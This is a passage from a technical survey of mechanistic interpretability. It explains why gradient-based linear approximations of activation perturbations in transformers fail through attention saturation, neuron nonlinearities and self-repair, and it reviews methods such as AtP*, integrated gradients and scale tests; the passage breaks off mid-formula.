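Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 10. If a perturbation raises the lower score by 10, the gradient underestimates the change in that token's attention weight by a factor of about 1,100. If the scores start equal, the gradient is accurate for a small change, but when one score rises by 10 it predicts a weight of 3, even though attention weights can't exceed 1.

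A position's score has to rise by log((1 - p)/p) to raise its attention weight from p to one half, if the other scores stay the same. The required increase is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 and 9.2 for a weight of 0.0001. Attention hardly moves until the increase gets close to this amount, and then a small further increase can shift most of the head's attention to that position.

The gradient can also vanish without saturation. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Removing both drops the output to 0. The gradient for each score is zero, which matches the effect of removing either position alone but not the effect of removing both. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Among the most important 1% of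 attention weights, they found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on their cutoff for treating two values as equivalent, but they found some cases in every input.

### Recomputing the softmax

Attribution patching takes its gradient from the original run, so if a softmax is saturated in that run, the estimated effect of replacing a query or key that feeds into it is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues saw this in Pythia-12B when they replaced activations from a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with activations from one about Beijing and China. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement substantially changed an attention weight.

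Their improved method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights p′ exactly and uses a gradient only for what comes after them. With m again for the measure of interest, the estimate is

Σ_j (p′_j - p_j) ∂m/∂p_j

In the earlier example of two positions whose attention scores differ by 10, suppose the first position's value contributes 3 to the logit difference at full attention weight and the second's contributes -1. Removing the gap between the scores lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1. The ordinary gradient predicts a change of -0.002. AtP* predicts -2, which is correct because everything after the attention weights is linear in this example.

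Applying the correction to all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model. On the Barcelona prompt, most of the reduction in wrongly overlooked components came from this correction rather than the method's other one, which deals with direct and indirect effects that cancel. Kramár and colleagues measured how well the method ranks components and how much compute it takes to find the most important ones, but they did not test how close its estimates are to the true effect sizes.

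AtP* solves only part of the problem for a perturbation of the residual stream, because it recomputes only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds into and treats the rest of the model as linear. A vector added to the stream at a middle layer can change queries and keys in every later attention layer, and any head in those layers may be saturated.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two runs instead of relying on a single point. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies this to attribution patching for the connections between components. The method also helps when the measure is the KL divergence from the original predictions, because that divergence is at its minimum in the original run and its gradient there is exactly zero.

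In the two-position example, ten evenly spaced gradients between gaps of 10 and 0 correctly give a change of 0.50. But if the gap goes from 10 to -10, nearly all of the change occurs in the middle, and the result depends on where the points fall. Four points give 0.71 and five give 1.14, while the true change is 1.00. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model and avoids regions where the gradient is nearly zero.

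Averaging gradients over several steps multiplies the computation. Zhang and Wang estimate that in models with 8 billion or more parameters, ten-step integrated gradients for individual heads take about 25 GPU-days per task. They instead use second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. These are also tiny at a saturated point. For the gap that shrinks from 10 to 0, one second-order step predicts a change of 0.003, while the actual change is 0.5. Five smaller steps predict 0.45.

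Real models show a similar difference between one step and several. On sentences with swapped names, a single second-order correction raised the error from 22% to 47% in Pythia-410M, while five steps lowered it to 18%. In GPT-2, one step reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and five steps reduced it to 3%. These errors come from the whole network after the patched component, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the attention layers.

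### Changing the rules for the gradient

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, instead drop the pattern term. They run the model normally but treat the attention weights as constants when they calculate the gradient. They also hold normalization scales constant and use special rules for activation functions. On 100 pairs of sentences with swapped names, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

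Leaving out a real part of the model's response helps a surprising amount. The method changes several rules at once, so the improvement may have little to do with attention, and the gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers. Holding the attention weights constant makes the gradient for every query and key zero, so the method can't detect a component that matters only because it redirects a later head. Similar rules remain in use, for example in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

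Edin and colleagues keep the pattern term but calculate its gradient from a softmax with a higher temperature, dividing the scores by 2 first. A gap of 10 then gives weights of 0.993 and 0.007, and the gradient is no longer close to zero. Their method, GIM, combines this change with the halved gradients and constant normalization scales. On a benchmark that tests how well a selected set of connections preserves the model's behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, integrated gradients 1.56 and ordinary attribution patching 0.93.

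Yet when Zhang and Wang compared GIM with real patching of one component at a time, GIM was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because GIM estimates what happens when several attention scores change together. GIM assumes that a perturbation changes them together, but Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the perturbation.

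### How a changed key brings in new content

Induction heads are a hard case for any linear prediction. They continue a repeated sequence: if "Aunt" came before "Sally" earlier in the text, they predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a model with two attention layers:

1. At "Sally", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes "Aunt" information into the stream.
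2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches the key at "Sally", because that key now contains the "Aunt" information.
3. The induction head attends to "Sally" and copies its identity, which raises the logit of "Sally".

Suppose the text also mentions Tom, without "Aunt" before his name, and the head's score for "Sally" is 8 higher than its score for "Tom". Adding the "Aunt" information to the stream at "Tom" raises the score for "Tom" by 16 at full strength. The head's weight on "Tom" rises from 0.0003 to 0.02 at a quarter of full strength, 0.5 at half and 0.98 at three quarters. The gradient predicts that the weight will increase by only 0.005 at full strength. The added vector contains nothing about the name Tom, but the model now predicts "Tom" because the head copies the name from the value already at that position.

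Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, tested the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". They used features, which are directions in the stream that an auxiliary network has learned and that often correspond to recognizable concepts. At "Sally", they removed features for the name of an aunt or uncle from the keys of selected heads, but not from the values. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. Changing a head's keys directly affects only its attention pattern, so a calculation that held the attention weights constant would have predicted no effect.

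A change in the query can do the same. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answered "Yes". Kamath and colleagues then replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of certain heads. Heads that respond to a match between colour and object attended less to "banana", while heads that respond to a mismatch attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No".

Perturbations that researchers optimize for a large effect may act by redirecting attention more than natural ones do. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They copied either the whole stream vector at a position from one run into another, or only its component along a direction trained to produce the other run's answer. At most of the places they tested, copying the single component changed the answer more than copying the whole vector, including at places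 where the whole vector had no significant effect. By freezing the later attention patterns, they found that the learned directions at those places acted mostly through attention weights. A strong effect from an optimized direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

Induction can still respond linearly to weak perturbations. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, repeated sequences of 64 random tokens and slightly shrank the first stream vector of one token. The final stream changed strongly at the position where the model should predict that token's second occurrence. In Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL, the size of this change was proportional to the perturbation as long as the perturbation was weak, which in Gemma meant up to about 10% of the vector. But shrinking a vector doesn't turn it into a different token,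 and Luick didn't test whether the attention patterns changed, so the response may have come mostly through the value term.

### Tracing attention scores to features

If a perturbation can redirect a head, it helps to know what determines the head's scores. Apart from position effects and biases, the score of position j for a head at position i is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √n

If each stream vector is a sum of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query position and one from the key position. Kamath and colleagues calculate each pair's contribution and add terms for biases and for the part of the stream that the features don't capture, so that the total equals the score.

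Several pairs of query and key features can contribute independently to an attention score. When Haiku continues a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" after a second "Aunt Mary", query features for "Mary" interact with key features for "the token after Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle in the query interact with the same kind of features in the key. Pairs that mix these two groups contribute little, so the head may still attend more to "Sue" after one feature is removed from the key.

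Other work looks for a few directions that explain most of a head's scores. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) uses a toy model with known features to study whether those features can be read directly from the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides scores into one part for an item's position in a list, one for its identity, and a remainder. In its language model example, position and identity leave some of the scores unexplained.

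*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) approximates the scores of five attention heads, apart from the effect of position, as a query term times a key term. The query term was positive on every prompt tested, so a perturbation that only makes it larger sharpens the attention pattern without changing the order of the key terms. It can also saturate the softmax. If the query term doubles, a gap of 5 between two scores becomes 10, and the slope of the softmax over those two scores falls from 0.0066 to 0.000045.

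One mechanism may also span several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into smaller components and traces attention to recent tokens to one query component and one key component in the same layer. Removing these components destroyed this attention in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

If we hold the normalization scale fixed, adding d to the stream at position j changes that position's score by exactly x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d / √n, however large d is. The new attention pattern also depends on the scores of all the other positions, because the softmax normalizes over all of them. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for every position but no automatic way to identify which of the other positions matter.

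Even an exact calculation for one head doesn't show how the rest of the model will respond. To stop Haiku from predicting "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it instead.

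## How MLP layers break the linear approximation and compensate for changes

An MLP layer has no attention pattern that a perturbation could redirect. If we hold the normalization scale fixed, its nonlinearity comes entirely from its neurons. Neuron k writes g(s_k) v_k, where g is the activation function and s_k is the dot product of the neuron's detector w_k with the normalized stream, plus a bias in some models. A perturbation that reaches the layer as a d changes the neuron's input to

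s_k + a (w_k · d)

which is exactly linear in the scale a, so only the activation function can cause an error.

### Distance to the bend

ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A ReLU neuron therefore responds linearly to a perturbation of any size, provided its input stays on the same side of zero. As a grows from zero, the input reaches the bend at

a = -s_k / (w_k · d)

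if this number is positive, and otherwise never. A short perturbation along w_k can cross the bend if the neuron starts close to it, while a much longer one perpendicular to w_k never does.

Take the stream (3, 4) again, with the first coordinate as A's logit and the second as B's. One later neuron computes max(0, first coordinate - 4) and writes that amount times (-1, 0). We add (a, 0):

| a | Neuron's activation | Final stream | True A minus B | First-order prediction |
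|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (3, 4) | -1 | -1 |
| 1 | 0 | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | (4, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | (4, 4) | 0 | 2 |

The linear approximation from the Jacobian at a = 0 is exact up to a = 1. Beyond that, the neuron cancels any further increase in a, and the error equals the amount by which the neuron's input exceeds its threshold. The same approximation is exact for the perturbations (0, a) and (-a, 0) for any positive a, because neither activates the neuron.

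The Jacobian at a = 2, on the other side of the threshold, correctly predicts that increasing the first coordinate changes nothing. But it also predicts that subtracting 3 changes nothing, when doing so would lower the logit difference from 0 to -2.

GELU bends gradually, so a linear prediction is never exact, but the curve is almost straight far from zero. If a neuron's input falls from 3 to 2, its output falls by 1.04, and the linear prediction from the slope at 3 is a fall of 1.01. If the input rises from -1 to 1, the output rises by 1.00, but the linear prediction is a fall of 0.17 because the slope at -1 is slightly negative.

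In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) isolate the error that arises when activation functions change slope. They calculate how a network would respond if every activation function kept its original slope, and call the rest of the response the activation transition. They apply this to weight changes in small image classifiers. Even with fixed slopes, the response to these changes is nonlinear because changed weights in different layers multiply each other, and these products caused most of the nonlinearity. A perturbation of the residual stream doesn't change the weights, so in a plain ReLU network the activation transition would be the entire error. The experiments on image classifiers don't show how large it is in a transformer.

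### Gated neurons

Most current models use gated neurons, which read two directions instead of one. In the notation of Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, a SwiGLU neuron writes

Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

where Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z) is another smooth function similar to ReLU. Gemma models use GELU in place of Swish.

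When the gate's input is large and positive, Swish returns almost the same number, so the neuron is approximately multiplying two linear functions of the stream. Suppose the gate's input is 5 and the other factor is 2, so the activation is about 10. If a perturbation raises both by 1, the activation rises by about 8, while the linear approximation gives 7. If it raises both by 4, the activation rises by about 44, while the linear approximation gives 28. The error grows with the square of the perturbation's size, from about 1 to about 16, even though the gate's input stays far from the region near zero where Swish bends.

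Edin and colleagues halve the gradient at this product, as they do for queries and keys. In the example above, halving would lower the predicted rise from 7 to 3.5, further from the true rise of 8.

If a perturbation changes only the factor w_in · x, the response is exactly linear, even if the factor changes sign and the neuron goes from adding w_out to subtracting it. Gerstner and Schütze found that many neurons in the 12 models they studied have almost perpendicular gate and input vectors, so a perturbation along w_in barely changes the gate in these neurons. But they also found that the two vectors often seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. A perturbation that represents the concept as a whole may well change both factors.

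Gerstner and Schütze also compared the direction each neuron reads from the stream (w_in) with the direction it writes to (w_out). In all 12 models, the median cosine similarity between the two was positive in the earlier layers and negative towards the end. When its gate is open, a neuron with negative similarity subtracts part of what it reads along w_in from the stream. Late layers therefore have more neurons that shrink a change than neurons that amplify it. The comparison uses only the weights, so it doesn't measure how often these neurons are active or how much they subtract.

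### The Hydra effect

Researchers call it compensation when later layers offset part of a perturbation's direct effect, or self-repair if the perturbation removes a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on another prompt, using 15 such replacements, and measured the logit of the token the model had originally favoured.

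If the other layers had not responded, this logit would have fallen by the replaced layer's direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after the replacement. In their examples with attention layers, one later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, while the others hardly changed. Some MLP layers lowered the favoured token's logit less than before.

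For attention layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect, most clearly for layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance across prompts. Attention contributed more of the compensation after replacements in earlier layers, while MLPs contributed nearly all of it after replacements in layer 23.

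### Self-repair of single heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of single attention heads, a smaller change than replacing a whole layer's output. They tested several model families on up to a million tokens of the Pile, which is more varied than a set of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is 0.3.

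Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens they showed almost none, and on others the correct token's logit was higher after the replacement than before. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation and describe two factors that contribute to it.

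The final normalization partly compensates for the removal of a head. A head that contributes strongly to the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing its output shortens the stream, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up the remaining contributions to every logit. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it scales up the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

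Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they call their measure directional rather than precise. They counted only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

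The second contribution comes from erasing neurons, which subtract part of what an earlier head wrote. When that head's output is removed, they subtract less. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases studied. But the important neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that partly cancelled out.

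### Compensation in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured compensation in six Pythia models on sentences like "John gave a drink to". They removed heads that copy the right name from earlier in the sentence, and split the response into parts that sum to the total. One part comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model already favours. When the name has less support, these heads suppress it less.

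To compare models, Gupta and colleagues estimated the response at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by weaker copy suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Restored by other components and normalization | about 0.18 | about 0.07 |
| Remaining loss | -0.05 | 0.38 |

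The smallest model overcompensated slightly, and the largest lost about three quarters of the heads' contribution. The OPT family showed a similar trend.

The net response in Pythia-12B is small, but individual responses are larger. In a test that removed a larger contribution, about 0.85, the remaining attention heads together restored only 0.07. Yet when Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive heads at their original outputs, the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88. They suggest that other heads changed in the opposite direction, but have not tested this. If so, predicting the total requires predicting many opposing responses accurately.

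Normalization contributed little in a similar experiment on GPT-2 XL. After ten heads were removed, the model restored 0.97 of the logit difference: 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, 0.32 from weaker copy suppression, and 0.14 from normalization. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 30% found for single heads, because Rushing and Nanda measured one token's logit, and rescaling adds more to a logit of 15 than to a difference of 4 between two logits.

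These experiments are recent, but the models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 12 billion parameters. The results therefore don't show whether compensation keeps shrinking in today's much larger models.

### What a Jacobian includes

A Jacobian accounts for compensation that starts immediately and grows in proportion to the change. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit, and a later component takes this as input and adds -0.7x. Deleting the first component therefore lowers the logit by 0.3x. The first-order prediction is exact because the logit's derivative with respect to x is 1 - 0.7 = 0.3, whereas the direct effect alone would give a drop of x. The Jacobian also includes rescaling by the final normalization, to first order.

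Much of the compensation in trained models seems to be of this kind. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers tend to write in partly opposite directions in five of seven model families, even without intervention. They then scaled what one layer of Llama 3.1 8B wrote before the next layer read it. The cosine similarity between the two layers' writes changed almost linearly as the scale went from zero to twice the normal size, and the correction weakened beyond that.

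They also calculated the Jacobian of the second layer's output and made it symmetric by averaging it with its transpose. They then examined the 50 eigenvectors of this symmetric matrix along which the first layer wrote most strongly. Together, these accounted for at least 15% of the variance in what the first layer wrote. Many had eigenvalues near -1, and another group had eigenvalues around 0.5. Patrawala and colleagues interpret an eigenvalue of -1 as complete reversal, which is slightly too strong. The second layer cancels a small change's component along that direction, but it may also write something perpendicular to that direction, and making the matrix symmetric can hide this.

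Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested proportionality directly in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the two answers. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and at each step measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions. They describe each contribution E by a straight line,

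E(λ) = own + γ λ

where λ is 1 for the neurons' normal value and -1 for the opposite one. For 68 of the 81, the slope γ was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative, which means that they opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for neurons in general.

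Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Since a straight line has the same slope everywhere, a Jacobian from the unperturbed run should include most of this compensation. But in models with two main neurons, moving both a little changed the later neurons by more than the sum of the separate changes, whereas a linear map would give the sum. The response also levelled off past λ = -1.

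### Backups that a Jacobian misses

A component that is completely inactive in the original run doesn't contribute to the Jacobian. For example, a different neuron could read the stream (3, 4), compute max(0, 2 - first coordinate), and write that amount times (1, 0). It is inactive at this point, so its slope is zero. If we subtract (3, 0), the first coordinate falls to 0 and the neuron adds 2 to it, so A's logit falls by 1 instead of the predicted 3.

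Two formulas from McGrath and colleagues show the same contrast between erasure and self-repair. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals u. In erasure, f is always -x. In self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, but the derivative correctly predicts this only for erasure.

The best-known backups in a real model are attention heads in GPT-2 small that help with the name task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that write the right name. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each separately.

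Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and effect when removed on its own as an irrelevant component. The real backups already contributed 0.57, so they were not fully dormant, but they were still hard to find from the original run. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by several methods and measured how often each placed a backup above another head, where guessing would give 50%. The best gradient method on the original run reached 66.5%. Comparing gradient scores from before and after the removal reached 93.8%, almost the same as comparing the effects of actual ablations.

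A second Jacobian, calculated after the change, therefore provides the information that the first one lacks. But these scores are for individual heads. A head with a low score can still respond to the main heads, and the full Jacobian would include that response. Gong and colleagues' method was also much worse at predicting which heads compensate outside this well-studied circuit, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 across four kinds of mechanism.

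A Jacobian can also predict too much compensation. Copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 XL normally lower the logit difference by 0.41. Removing ten name-copying heads weakens this effect by 0.32. If the copy-suppression heads stopped suppressing entirely, they would add only another 0.09 of compensation, but a linear prediction would keep increasing with the size of the change.

### Learned mechanism or artefact

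Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models have a dedicated mechanism for self-repair. They became more doubtful when they found that normalization, which needs no such mechanism, causes part of the effect. Ablation can also produce combinations of activations that no text would produce, so the model was never trained to handle them. Some apparent self-repair may just be an odd response to these activations. Setting a head's output to zero is especially risky because it can considerably change the length of the residual stream vector.

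Later work supports this concern. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution, and gives synthetic examples where doing so activates hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that interaction effects grow as the replacement activation gets farther from the original.

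The artefact explanation is harder to reconcile with the results of Patrawala and colleagues, who found layers correcting each other in ordinary runs. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent early in training and appeared about a fifth of the way through, so the model learned it. Ahmad and colleagues also found compensation while keeping the perturbed neurons within their natural range. The combination of activations may still have been unnatural, since a neuron had its value for a false statement while the rest of the network was processing a true one. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response where they checked.

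Gupta and colleagues found compensation after a different kind of damage. They stored the weights of ten attention heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, so the heads still worked but less accurately. The heads' direct contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70, but the logit difference itself fell by only 0.54. The rounding was deliberately crude, so the result doesn't show how much compensation to expect after ordinary compression.

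Even if models learn to compensate during training, they may not have learned it as a defence against damage. An earlier suggestion was that compensation comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. They speculate that training itself might occasionally break components, which would make backups useful, but they have no direct evidence for this.

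Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, according to which many layers gradually improve a running guess at the next token. If one head doesn't make an improvement, a later head that can do the same job can make it instead. Consistent with this, some heads write less when they receive a copy of their own output. However, Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that the model doesn't compensate for the loss of heads with basic jobs, such as induction heads.

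In the smaller Pythia models, compensation may be a side effect of overshoot. The right name's lead is larger halfway through the network than in the final output, and later layers reduce it. Removing the heads that create the lead leaves them less to reduce. The two largest models don't overshoot, and they also have less suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues saw the overshoot and the suppression develop broadly together during training, but did not intervene to test whether one causes the other.

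Training on a particular task can also strengthen compensation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the name task steadily increased one attention head's self-repair, until the behaviour changed abruptly.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "repair" is the wrong word, because the later neurons oppose the signal all the time and removing the signal only removes the opposition. This fits the evidence on erasing neurons and copy suppression well. It fits the backup heads in GPT-2 small less completely, because Ahmad and colleagues found that only seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line rule.

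## How large a perturbation can be before the approximation fails

Normalization, attention and neurons each bend the response to a perturbation in their own way, but wherever the network is smooth, one formula gives the combined error. Let m(a) be the logit difference after we add a d to the stream at layer l. By Taylor's theorem,

m(a) = m(0) + a m′(0) + (a²/2) m″(c)

for some c between 0 and a. The slope m′(0) equals g_l · d, so a m′(0) is the first-order prediction of the change, and the last term is its exact error. The second derivative m″ is dᵀ H d, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the stream. Only the curvature along d matters.

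If the curvature is at most K in size everywhere between 0 and a, the error is at most K a² / 2. When a doubles, this bound quadruples but the predicted change doubles, so the error relative to the predicted change can double.

The gated neuron from the previous section behaves this way. Its gate's input starts at 5 and its other factor at 2, and the perturbation raises both by a. If we treat the gate as passing its input on unchanged, which is nearly true at 5, the activation is (5 + a)(2 + a) = 10 + 7a + a²:

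| a | Predicted rise | True rise | Error | Error as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 7% |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 14 | 18 | 4 | 29% |
| 4 | 28 | 44 | 16 | 57% |

The formula doesn't apply where a ReLU neuron crosses its threshold, because the slope changes abruptly there. It also fails where a router switches a token to another expert, because the output itself can jump, and a bound on the curvature doesn't limit the size of that jump.

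### Why no single size is safe

The error is at most a tenth of the predicted change if a is at most 0.2 |g_l · d| / K. The slope and curvature depend on the prompt, the position, the layer, the direction and the tokens whose logits we compare, so two perturbations of the same length at the same place can have very different safe ranges. K can't be determined from the original run alone, because it is the largest curvature anywhere along the perturbation. With a saturated attention head, for example, the slope and curvature both start close to zero, but the curvature can be larger further along.

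Absolute sizes also don't carry over between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses persona vectors to change how sycophantic a model is. In Gemma, the vectors for critical personas differed most from random vectors at a coefficient of 2,000, while in Qwen some conditions had already degraded at 500. Expressing the perturbation's size as a fraction of the residual stream's norm probably removes part of this difference, but the limit still depends on the direction and the prompt.

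### Two tests

The reliable way to find the safe range is to run the model at several perturbation sizes. For a given direction, we compute the gradient once, then compare the change it predicts with the actual change at, for example, a quarter, half, one and two times the intended size. If the error roughly quadruples each time the size doubles, it comes from ordinary curvature, and the approximation will be more accurate for a smaller perturbation. If the error jumps, the perturbation has probably changed where an attention head attends or crossed some other threshold.

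Including negative scales helps because m(a) + m(-a) - 2m(0) is zero for a linear response, and we can check this without computing a gradient.

A perturbation can pass the scale test and still not combine linearly with another. We therefore also need to compare the effect of two perturbations together with the sum of their separate effects:

m(d₁ + d₂) - m(d₁) - m(d₂) + m(0)

For small perturbations d₁ and d₂ in a smooth network, the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately d₁ᵀ H d₂, which can be large even if d₁ᵀ H d₁ and d₂ᵀ H d₂ are both zero. This happened in the attention example with two positions, where raising one position's value and shifting attention weight towards it each had an effect that was exactly linear in scale, but the two effects didn't add.

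### Flat regions with sharp boundaries

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran something close to the scale test in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. For each pair of prompts, they recorded the stream at the last position after the first layer to get a vector A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B - A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final stream moved.

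For two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance in Qwen2-0.5B grew almost in proportion to α. But for "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word, the final stream hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

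They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, each ten tokens long, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Inside a flat region, the Jacobian correctly predicts that a small perturbation has little effect, but it does not predict the jump in the output when a larger perturbation crosses the region's boundary. At a boundary, the slope is so steep that a linear prediction greatly overstates the effect of a larger perturbation.

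A stable region is much larger than a region in which no neuron crosses its threshold. Between one prompt and the other, Qwen2-0.5B typically crossed a single boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates in its last layer changed sign. Lanzillotta and Hofmann also found that in image classifiers, many neurons switched on or off in the background of a picture but contributed little to the change in the output. The number of neurons that cross a threshold is therefore a poor measure of how far the response is from linear.

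These experiments replaced the vector very early in the network, which is almost like changing the last token. When Janiak and colleagues replaced it after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. Their measure also reduces the response to a single distance. A straight curve is therefore consistent with a linear response but doesn't prove one, since the final residual stream could change direction while its distance from the original grows at a steady rate.

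A later paper, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), treats the flat regions as a form of error correction and compares directions that probably represent features with directions that don't. It rotates the stream vector towards each direction without changing its length, so that differences in length can't explain the results. The flat regions are more pronounced when measured further downstream, which suggests that many layers contribute to them.

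*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the stream and found that the stream's component along it decayed exponentially over the next layers. The cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed streams also returned towards 1, but this is weaker evidence of correction, because the stream's norm grows with depth and the similarity would rise even if the vector remained intact. Decay alone does not make the response nonlinear, since the Jacobian includes any correction that removes a fixed fraction of the perturbation at each layer. A flat region with a sharp edge requires the correction to weaken once the perturbation is large enough.

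### Random and realistic directions

Adding random noise is the simplest way to test a model's sensitivity, but it can overestimate the perturbation size at which the linear approximation fails. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to perturbations towards an activation vector it produces on other text than to perturbations in random directions.

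It also built artificial stream vectors from the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a stream vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Choosing features with realistic statistics made these vectors behave more like real ones, but they still lacked the flat regions around them. The model's tolerance for small changes therefore seems to depend on starting from a vector it would actually produce, and may be lower in experiments that start from an already altered stream.

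In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), the measure is the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions. As the perturbation gets longer, the divergence typically stays low and then rises more or less linearly. This looks like a stable region followed by a boundary, but exactly linear logits would give the same shape. If token v has the original probability p_v and its logit changes by a δ_v, the divergence from the original predictions to the new ones is

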